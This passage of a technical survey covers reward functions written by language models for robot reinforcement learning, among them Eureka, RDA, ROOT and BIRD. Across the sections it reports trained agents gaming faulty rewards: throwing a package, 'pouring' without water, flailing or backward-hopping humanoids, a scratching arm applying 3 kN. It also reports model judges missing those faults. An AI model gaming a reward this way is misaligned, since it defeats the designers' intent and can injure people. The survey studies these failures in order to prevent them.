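|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
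| Participant without the score | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| Participant with the score | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 100% |

The engine penalties may explain much of the difference. Landing safely instead of crashing adds 22 to the return, including 2 for the legs. Each step that an engine fires subtracts 0.1, so 220 firings cancel that gain, and a slow, careful descent could use that many.

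The score did not reflect this fault. The reward that never led to a landing scored 0.68, higher than the 0.62 for the one that always did. The score counts every pair of runs equally, whether the pair compares a landing with a crash or a quick landing with a slightly slower one. It also does not measure how easily an agent can learn from the reward. One participant's reward, which gave 1,000 for a safe landing and zero for everything else, scored 0.73 but led to a landing on the pad only 17% of the time.

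Tuning was still laborious with the score, taking each person 44 adjustments on average compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program fit the eight weights to 148 of the expert's comparisons. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the task's reference reward, which the task's designers had weighted by hand.

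## Eureka and other systems in which language models write the reward

Since 2023, several research groups have used a language model to write the whole reward function as code, trained an agent on it, and had the model revise the code based on the results. The best-known of these systems, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. On 24 of the tasks, these rewards did at least as well as the ones human experts had written.

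### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka automates the trial-and-error loop that most designers follow by hand:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term.
3. The program trains one agent on each reward that runs without errors.
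4. It scores each agent with a task metric, such as running speed, and keeps the reward that produced the best agent.
5. It writes a report on that agent's training, which lists the value of each term, the task metric and the episode length at ten points.
6. GPT-4 reads the best reward and its report, and writes 16 new versions.

In each search, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 rewards. One search took less than a day on eight GPUs.

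In Eureka, the average score on the nine single-robot tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the task metric, without a report on each reward term. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 rewards did better than writing 32 at once and keeping the best.

GPT-4 chooses the terms, the weights and the revisions. People still supply the simulator, the task description, the task metric and the settings of the learning algorithm. They also wrote the advice GPT-4 receives with each report, which is to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changes during training, and to rescale a term that is much larger than the others.

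### One reward before and after a revision

The appendix to the Eureka paper includes a reward for making a humanoid run as fast as possible, along with its next revision. The task metric is forward speed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speed term | exp(speed) | exp(speed / 5) |
| Posture term | exp(torso height) | exp(torso height / 10) |
| Energy term | None | −exp(size of the action / 5) |
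| Weight on each term | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from speeding up from 4 to 5 m/s | 93.8 | 0.49 |
| Gain from standing 10 cm taller | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Best task score | 3.79 | 4.37 |

All the weights are 1, so the divisors inside the exponentials set the trade-offs. Under the first reward, the speed term grew from about 1 to 204 during training while the posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little effect and raised both divisors to balance the terms. This made the speed term about 190 times weaker and the posture term only about 30 times weaker, so posture now counts about six times as much relative to speed.

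The revision also made falls matter more. Because exp(0) is 1, a robot that stands still also receives the speed term, in effect a hidden alive bonus. Under the first reward, a robot running at 4 metres per second earned about 58 per step and a standing robot about 4.3, so the runner earned more overall if it stayed up for more than 7% of the episode. Under the second, a runner that uses half of each motor's range earns about 1.8 and a standing robot about 1.1, which raises the break-even point to 64%. By the end of training under the first reward, episodes averaged only about 136 steps, presumably because the robot fell. GPT-4's explanation did not include this effect.

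The higher score is the best of a new batch of candidates, each trained once, so part of the improvement may be luck.

### The comparison with human-written rewards

The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, which were distributed with the benchmarks as reference rewards. Nine of the tasks come from Isaac Gym, a simulator for training many robots in parallel, and 20 from a benchmark in which two robot hands work together.

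Ma and colleagues say that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks. That percentage matches 24 of 29, a count that includes ties. They also report an average improvement of 52%, based on the score

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. On opening a cabinet drawer, one Eureka reward scored 11.98.

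The comparison favours the human rewards because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. It also favours Eureka, which chose its rewards using the same metric that decided the comparison. A human designer who also wanted a robot to move smoothly or save energy would have given up some speed, and the metric does not account for smoothness or energy use.

Later work repeated the basic result with a newer model. On 12 tabletop tasks from another benchmark, Eureka running on GPT-5 reached a success rate of 87%, compared with 74% for the benchmark's own dense rewards.

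Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin, and learned to complete many spins in a row. Hands trained on either stage alone could not complete a single spin. All three versions used rewards from Eureka, so the experiment shows that the two-stage training mattered but does not test whether a human-written reward would have failed. The researchers, not GPT-4, planned the two stages.

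Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, but they were usually also sums of terms with fixed weights. One reward for turning an object in the hand is 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spinning too fast. Others multiply two terms. The drawer reward that scored 11.98 is a plain sum of three terms with no printed weights, but one term is exp(20 × drawer opening). At the opening that counts as success, this term is about 2,400, while the two terms for reaching the handle are at most 1 each.

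### When the task metric is wrong

Eureka keeps whichever reward scores best on the task metric, so an error in the metric carries over into the reward. In one two-handed task, the robot must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The metric counts a success once the kettle's spout is within 5 cm of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out.

For this task, Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise the human reward:

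| Term | Weight in the human reward | Weight after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Spout close to the bucket | 1 | 5 |
| Right hand far from the kettle | −1 | −3 |
| Left hand far from the bucket | −1 | −2 |

GPT-4 also rescaled the terms, which made the two penalties much smaller. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. Neither version has a term for water, and nothing in the search favored adding one.

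The task descriptions have faults too. The descriptions given to GPT-4 for two of the door tasks use almost the same words to describe closing an open door. However, one task's printed metric requires a distance between door handles of more than 0.5, and the other's requires less than 0.5. A designer who read only the descriptions would write the same reward for both. Eureka can recover from a misleading description because it receives the scores, but not from a misleading metric.

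For the running humanoid, the metric was accurate but incomplete, so Ma and colleagues replaced it with comments from a person who watched each trained agent and described what was wrong. The first reward produced squat jumps. GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and the robot waddled with its body close to the ground. After GPT-4 doubled the weight on an upright torso and added a penalty for a low one, the robot hopped on one foot. The next revision addressed the hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

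Twenty students then compared videos of the final robot trained with comments and the fastest robot from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a little slower.

### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, relies more on people than Eureka does because engineers program the reward terms in advance. A language model first fills in a template that describes the desired motion, such as a torso height and a forward speed. A second prompt then turns the description into calls to the engineers' reward terms. This keeps the model from writing a faulty term, but also limits it to combining the terms the engineers provided.

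Ma and colleagues built their own version of Language to Rewards as a baseline, with terms modelled on the human-written rewards and equal weights. It roughly matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but did much worse on harder ones. Its humanoid reward set a target speed of 3.6 metres per second, so running faster lowered the reward, although the task was to run as fast as possible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original, which Yu and colleagues designed for one robot performing many tasks, with a template written for that robot.

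Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, does not use the template. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes Python code directly from a stated goal, then revises it after a person watches the trained agent and comments. The revisions don't require a task metric, but someone has to watch an agent after every round. Eureka trains up to 80 agents in one search, far more than most people would be willing to watch.

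### Safety instructions for real robots

Eureka evaluates its rewards in a simulator, where a robot cannot burn out a motor. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the system to real robots in *DrEureka* and found this to be a problem. A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so without safety instructions the search tends to favour rewards that omit safety terms such as a torque penalty.

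Ma and colleagues ask in the original prompt for terms that keep the robot stable and its movements smooth, so GPT-4 sets all the weights together and the search tests them together. If an engineer instead added a torque penalty to the finished reward, GPT-4 would have chosen the other weights without it, and too large a penalty can make the robot overly cautious, as the sections on driving and walking described. Selection still depends on a score from the simulator, so the prompt's request affects which rewards GPT-4 writes but not how the program ranks them.

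DrEureka also has the language model choose how to vary the simulator's physics during training, so the robot can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The program changes one property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the first trained policy still works. The language model then picks which properties to vary and how widely, within those ranges.

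On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than policies trained with a human-designed reward and human-chosen physics settings. A real robot hand turned a cube nearly 300% more often in a fixed time than with the human design, though this figure is for the best of several policies. The four-legged robot also balanced on a yoga ball for minutes at a time, a task that had no human design to compare against. These results combine the effects of the reward and the physics settings, so they do not show how much the safety instructions contributed. The researchers also tested the system with one part removed at a time and concluded that every part was essential.

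### Choosing terms and weights separately

When a language model rewrites a whole reward function, it changes the terms and the weights at once, so a good term can disappear because it had a bad weight. R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) handles the terms and the weights separately. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) reports that R* evolves the structure of the reward as a set of modules and learns the parameters from preferences between recorded runs. According to *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), R* creates new structures by exchanging pieces of code between existing rewards.

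This division is suited to correcting the errors described in the previous section, where participant P25 ranked the four states sensibly but gave them badly spaced numbers. With the structure fixed, a program can adjust the numbers until the reward ranks the recorded runs correctly. The result still depends on whose preferences the program uses.

MLREF keeps a permanent library of reward terms, and each reward is a weighted sum of terms from it. A term's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment of it and partly on how closely its value tracked the task metric during training. If a round of changes makes every agent worse, the program restores the earlier library. Liu and colleagues report that, across 17 tasks, MLREF's results were 25.2% better than those of the strongest earlier systems for locomotion and 6.6% better for manipulation.

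Setting weights by correlation with the task metric would probably weaken an energy penalty, even if the designer wanted the robot to save power. A robot uses more energy as it learns to run, so the energy term in its reward falls while the task metric rises. The program would reduce the term's weight because of this negative correlation.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the weighted sum almost entirely. Their language model divides the task into stages and writes a function that estimates the robot's progress through them. Their method uses this estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping and adds a bonus for success. A badly scaled estimate can slow learning, but Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping does not change which policy is best. But the printed formula does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the guarantee may fail if a robot can end an episode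 early. On some difficult manipulation tasks, their method succeeded nearly every time, while the baselines, including Text2Reward, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

### Gran Turismo: comparing videos of races

For many tasks nobody has a good metric. A racing game records finishing positions, but a driver should also obey the rules and race fairly, which is harder to put into numbers. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced the metric with the judgement of a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text. (The first author is Michel Ma, not the Yecheng Jason Ma of Eureka.)

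Their system writes rewards for a car in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. A language model, GPT-4o, writes several weighted sums and chooses the weights. After training, GPT-4.1 looks at video and driving data from every pair of agents and picks the better one. The program converts these choices into a strength *s* for each agent, such that

probability that agent A is preferred to agent B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

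The strongest agent's reward goes forward to the next round, along with written comments from a person who watches only that agent.

A full training run takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the researchers used shorter runs during the search. They also screened rewards before training with the score of Muslimani and colleagues from the previous section, using GPT-4.1's earlier choices instead of a person's ranking. They trained with only the highest-scoring rewards.

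The baseline was GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined its reward over a long period. Ma and colleagues report that their system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy from a deliberately vague description of the task. They ran ten searches. They give finishing positions for all ten, the best five and the single best, but compare detailed driving statistics only for the best five. All the races used the same car and track.

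The screening has two limitations. It relies on the same vision-language model that picks the winners, so if GPT-4.1 consistently misses a fault, the program may discard the rewards that would have corrected it. The score also uses the average reward per step instead of the return. A constant bonus for every step raises every clip's average equally and leaves the score unchanged, but it can change what an agent learns when episodes differ in length. The researchers chose the average because the recorded clips vary in length and a race resembles a task that never ends.

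### RDA: judging each stage of a task

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also uses video, but its system, RDA, tries to identify what went wrong as well as which agent was better. GPT-5 divides the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks and writes rewards with terms for each. After training, it examines 20 images from each of three runs per agent and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewords the subtask that caused the most trouble and revises the reward to match.

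Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, using GPT-5 and the same amount of training for both, and with the benchmarks' own rewards. A different model, GPT-4.1, watched videos of the trained agents and rated how well they followed the instruction:

| Reward | Rating, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Rating, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
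| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

The two systems therefore differ mainly in how the humanoids do their tasks. In one task, the robot must walk behind a package and push it gently to a target with both hands. Eureka's robot threw the package to the target, which satisfied the success test. RDA's robot also passed early in the search by leaning on the package with its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of that reward. The rating of RDA's robot rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's.

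The ratings are rough. The paper describes them as scores from 1 to 5 divided by 5, so the minimum should be 0.2, but it reports 0.08 for the human reward on the package task, so the actual conversion must have been different.

In tests on the package task and a charger-plugging task, the video analysis accounted for most of the improvement. Adding it to a version of Eureka that reused earlier training raised the average rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. Dividing the task into subtasks raised success to 100%. A complete search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours.

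RDA removes the numeric metric from the choice of winners, but the reward still includes a bonus for passing the success test. A language model can also write a reward whose small per-step terms add up to more than that bonus, as GPT-5's first printed reward for the package task shows. It gives up to 1.1 per step for things such as standing upright, touching the package and being near the target, and a single bonus of 8 for success, which ends the episode. At the discount factor of 0.98 used in training, a robot that receives 0.5 per step indefinitely has a return of 25, so it does better to stop just short of the target than to finish, like the robot beside its goal in the first section.

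In a run that Lee and colleagues published for this task, the package stopped close to the target and stayed there until time ran out. The logged terms differ in name from those in the printed reward, so the robot may have trained on another draft. GPT-5 reported that the package had missed the success threshold but did not identify the incentive to wait. Later versions completed the task.

Some conflicts between terms persisted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

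### ROOT: specifying the gait

Sadikoglu and colleagues built ROOT for instructions about how a robot should move, such as telling a four-legged robot to trot rather than just go forward. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, while in a pace, legs on the same side move together. A reward for speed alone cannot distinguish the two gaits.

RDA and Eureka always revise the best reward from the latest round. ROOT keeps a tree of every reward it has tried, each stored with the trained policy, a description of the policy's video, and a note on what the last change achieved. Before each revision, one language-model role proposes a change, a second criticises it, and a third chooses which earlier reward to start from. If a revision improves leg movement but ruins the posture, the search can return to an earlier reward and try a different change.

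The researchers tested ROOT on seven tasks with four simulated robots against five other systems, including Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured each gait from the simulator's data, separately from the generated reward:

| Task | ROOT | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 9.8% |
| Pace | 78.4% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 13.7% |
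| Canter | 70.5% | 0.8% | 67.8% | 1.4% |
| Sideways crawl, like a crab | 47.7% | 1.8% | 65.2% | 32.3% |
| Low creep, like a spider | 35.5% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.0% |

ROOT was the only one of the six systems to rank first or second on every task. However, each figure is for one selected policy, so the table does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the whole search. Removing the saved history cut the average for the last three tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%.

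People who compared pairs of videos preferred ROOT's robots 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. Three vision-language models gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 for following the instruction, against 3.56 for the best alternative. But they also gave Language to Rewards 4.61 for a trot with an accuracy of only 9.8%, measured from simulator data, when ROOT's trot got 4.67. Another system, LAPP, got 3.94 for a trot with an accuracy of zero. Accuracy here is the product of scores for staying up, keeping to the requested speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly, so a robot can fail in several ways. The models' ratings mostly didn't reflect these failures, so a search that selected rewards by such ratings could have kept the ones that produced them.

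The trot also worked on a real robot. In seven or eight trials per controller, ROOT's policy stepped more regularly than both the manufacturer's controller and one trained on a hand-designed reward, but the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs more closely in sync.

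## Tests in 2026 of rewards written by language models

Most of the systems in the previous section were tested on their own tasks, with their own training settings and their own version of Eureka as a baseline, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a program that runs 14 published methods in one framework. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh used it to compare six of them. The six methods performed similarly. Some of the humanoids that scored highly flailed instead of walking.

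### Six methods with one training budget

Eureka, R* and RDA appeared in the previous section. Of the other three methods, REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, RF-Agent searches a tree of earlier rewards, and CARD writes one reward per round and tries to discard bad ones before training. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six. Every search except CARD's had five rounds of eight rewards, with one policy trained per reward, usually for 1 million steps. CARD used about a tenth of the steps.

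The 21 tasks came from four suites: ten tabletop tasks for a robot arm (Meta-World), five standard Gymnasium tasks, four in which an arm helps a person (Assistax), and walking and crawling from HumanoidBench. REvolve scored best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method had a consistent lead larger than the uncertainty.

Rewards from the same batch can differ greatly in how well they train a policy. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the policy trained with the best of eight rewards succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

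The BIRD researchers also switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Across nine tasks, four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the point in training at which the policy earned the most under that reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

In 30 comparisons, chance could easily make one useless choice look helpful, but four would be more than expected. Feedback on each reward term was among the choices with no clear benefit, although it helped in Eureka's own tests. Eureka used GPT-4 and different tasks, and the BIRD study did not vary the model, so both results may be right.

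The researchers then started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tabletop tasks. The best configuration added five simple choices to RDA. That configuration and a variant that ranks rewards by the reference reward took the top two places across all 21 tasks, and kept them when the researchers left out the tasks used in development.

### Later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients

Scores improved less with each round of the search. The BIRD paper suggests this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the weights instead of changing the structure. If so, the language model spends much of the search on tuning that engineers used to do by hand.

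They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the human-written reference reward. The measure is unaffected by potential-based shaping, and is 0 for two rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the tabletop tasks, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference, and five rounds of revision did not bring them closer. The searches found better policies, but among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The distance also had almost no correlation with the trained policy's score.

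This supports the remark about coefficients only indirectly, since a reward could change a great deal and stay equally far from the reference. The starting distance may also make the language model look better at writing rewards than it is. The program did not give the model the reference rewards, but the benchmarks are public and may have been in its training data.

Revision still helped on some hard tasks. When Eureka could write only 16 rewards, it did about equally well on seven of the ten tabletop tasks however it divided the rewards into rounds. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

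### High scores for strange walking

The reward for walking in *HumanoidBench* (2024) multiplies its terms:

reward = height × upright × effort × speed

| Factor | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| Height | The head is at least 1.65 m above the ground |
| Upright | The torso is within about 26° of vertical |
| Effort | The motors do no work (the factor never falls below 0.8) |
| Speed | The robot moves forward at 1 m/s or faster |

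Outside these ranges, the other three factors fall smoothly towards zero. Because the factors are multiplied, as in the driving reward, standing still earns little, however good the posture. But a product also sets trade-offs, and here a robot that strains every motor loses at most a fifth of its reward. No factor covers how the legs or arms move.

Other tasks in the suite add their reward terms together. In one, the robot has to reach a point with its left hand. At each step it gets up to 5 for an upright pelvis, 5 for a hand within a metre of the target and 10 more for a hand within 5 cm, minus a tiny penalty for speed. A robot that stands upright with its hand a little under a metre from the target therefore collects half the maximum at every step.

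The BIRD researchers watched clips of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling. Nine exceeded 75% of the reference reward (apparently 75% of 700, the return that counts as success), and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, they also wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned policies.

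The backward hopper's reward doesn't match the paper's definition of speed. *HumanoidBench* defines speed relative to the direction the robot faces, which would give a backward hop almost no reward, so the code presumably measures speed along a fixed direction.

The rocking robot may have exploited the same reward fault as the simulated bicycle. The speed factor approaches zero when the robot moves backwards but never becomes negative, so moving backwards does not reduce the reward already earned. A robot that drifts forward at 1 m/s for two-thirds of the time and returns at 2 m/s for the remaining third ends where it started, yet it earns about 667 over 1,000 steps if it stays upright with little effort. This figure is calculated from the printed walking formula, and the researchers do not explain how their controller earned its score.

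For these two tasks, the methods that select on a numerical score, such as Eureka and REvolve, ranked their candidates by the human-written reference reward. The strange gaits are therefore evidence against that reward at least as much as against the generated ones. The kettle task in the previous section had the same problem.

### A scratch with 3 kilonewtons of force

One Assistax task is to scratch a person's itching arm. A policy trained on a generated reward scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate reward representing the person's preferences. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

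The reference reward does include terms for contact force. Their weights may have been too low, or a brief spike may have barely changed the total over 1,000 steps. The BIRD researchers do not say which. Either way, a limit on peak force would catch the problem, whereas an average could hide it.

### How far to trust the raters

Only two people, both authors on the paper, rated the clips. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They rated 257 clips for completion (whether the robot did the task) and 214 for naturalness (whether it did the task as they expected).

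| Suite | Clips | Correlation between completion ratings and score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gymnasium | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 |

The small panel matters little for the backward hopping result, since few people would call that a normal walk. It matters more for other results. On clips that both raters saw, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

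Claude Opus 5 also rated completion from images. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice as much as the human ratings did. A search that relies on such a judge may lose guidance just as its policies become good. Some of the judge's disagreements could be correct, since the benchmark scores also have faults, but the camera sometimes hid what mattered, which people noticed and had the clips rendered again.

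### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined individual rewards and found two common faults in those that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. Nine of their 13 tasks are gridworlds, in which an agent turns, moves forward, and picks up or uses objects.

The first failure, called reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, moving forward indefinitely is worth up to 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode.

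The second fault is reward code that uses the simulator's interface incorrectly. In the gridworld, action 0 turns left and action 2 moves forward, but some rewards used the wrong numbers. Others read data fields that the documentation did not mention. Such code can look sensible but reward the wrong action. When Wang and colleagues supplied a complete description of the interface, their automated checks found no such errors in the rewards they tested.

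Their remedy is to train briefly on the new reward, look for warning signs and ask the model to revise it, up to three times. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, for instance, the program warns the model of possible reward hacking. Success rates, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Task reward alone | One-shot generated reward | After guided revision | Human-written reward |
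|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap, the agent must pass a strip of lava. It could already learn to do this from the task reward, and the one-shot rewards made it perform worse. Revising them recovered only part of the lost performance. In FourRooms, even the human-written reward hurt performance.

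One-shot rewards in DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. In a smaller test that trained agents from five random starting points on each of five rewards, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation. Anyone using a single generated reward for such a task therefore risks getting a poor one, and a second training run on the same reward won't show how much the results would differ with another.

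One revision history shows a milder form of flooding. The first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key before the door opened. Holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door, and opening it ended the per-step reward. The agent therefore had a reason to delay the next stage, like the arm that kept holding its brick. The final version rewarded each milestone only once and penalized standing still for too long. Success rose from 29% in the first short trial to 99% after full training.

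### What guided revision added

Revision alone may not explain the improvement from 58.3% to 97.6%, because the model also received a list of common mistakes to avoid when it was revising the rewards. Wang and colleagues tested this on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. When the model received only the results and a request to improve, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received the general list of mistakes, but no warnings about the particular reward, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from advice that the model could have had at the start.

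A stricter comparison used the same interface description and the same list for the first attempt and the revisions. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With these fuller instructions, Claude Opus 5's first attempts already averaged 91.1% success on DoorKey-8×8. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, generating two rewards and improving the better one did about as well as the guided method.

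The warnings were false for running robots. The cheetah and hopper tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero beside an average return of about 2,000 and reported reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning rule with one based on falling or stagnant returns, which stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve results. A hopper trained on the default reward for the same total number of episodes reached a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original revision method.

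The reward-hacking warning may also have raised false alarms in the gridworlds. In a test with three runs, switching it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. High reward with low success can mean that an agent is repeatedly collecting bonuses, but it can also mean that the agent has learned only the first half of the task.

### Rewards that look bad to a beginner

Searches of this kind assume that good rewards produce better trial results than bad ones. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, examined when that is true. They copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the copies by task success. Because the copies started with the same skill, differences in their success came from the rewards or from chance.

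In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer, repeated trials often disagreed about which reward was best when they started after 500 training updates. The results became reliable after 1,000 updates if each trial lasted at least 200 more updates, and after 1,500 if the trials were shorter. A weak policy never reaches the situations in which the rewards differ, so a trial run that early can reject a reward that would work well for a better policy.

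The best reward can also change during training. For the drawer, Wu and colleagues used an easy, dense reward for the first 50 updates and then switched to one closer to the task:

| Training | Best success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the trials | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for 50 updates, then the task-like reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |

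These are averages over eight runs that varied widely. The best scores in the first and last rows did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.305), and even the best schedule lost more than half of its peak score by the end.

Humans designed those rewards. For rewards written by language models, the method selected a switch for one set and no switch for another, so training on an easy reward for 50 updates is not a general recipe. On a cube-stacking task, every schedule failed, so the trials gave no basis for ranking them.

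Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the length of their trial runs. On KeyCorridor, the final success rate was 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500, and 100% with 800. These results are only suggestive, since there were three runs for each length, but they fit the idea that short trials can lead the model to rewrite a sound reward.

### Whether better search widens the gap

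The BIRD researchers hypothesise that as these methods improve, the gap between score and natural behaviour will widen unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not track naturalness from round to round or test whether it was worse under the stronger methods.

The humanoid results make it plausible that, when flailing scores high on the reference reward, a stronger search is more likely to find a reward that produces flailing. Pan and colleagues had already shown that more capable agents can do better on a faulty reward while doing worse on the true one, though they varied the agent and not the search for a reward.

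In the same study, however, higher benchmark scores went with more natural behaviour across all the clips that people rated for naturalness (a correlation of 0.47, and 0.71 on the tabletop tasks). Only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings looked clearly unnatural. There may be few strange ways to succeed at a task such as pressing a button. But these figures compare weak policies with strong ones, so they don't establish what happens when a search raises an already good score. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a positive correlation between the two rewards did not prevent failure.

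RDA is better evidence for the second half of the hypothesis, because it selects rewards by judging videos of the behaviour. Lee and colleagues increased the number of rewards per round from one to eight on two tasks, pushing a package and plugging in a charger. The average rating for following the instruction rose from 0.46 to 0.84, and success rose from 20% to 100%.

But a language model gave those ratings, and it could miss the same faults as the one inside RDA. In that case, a stronger search would find behaviour that both models rate highly but a person would reject. A direct test would run searches of different strengths on the same tasks and have outside raters, who don't know the purpose of the study, judge the best policy from each round.
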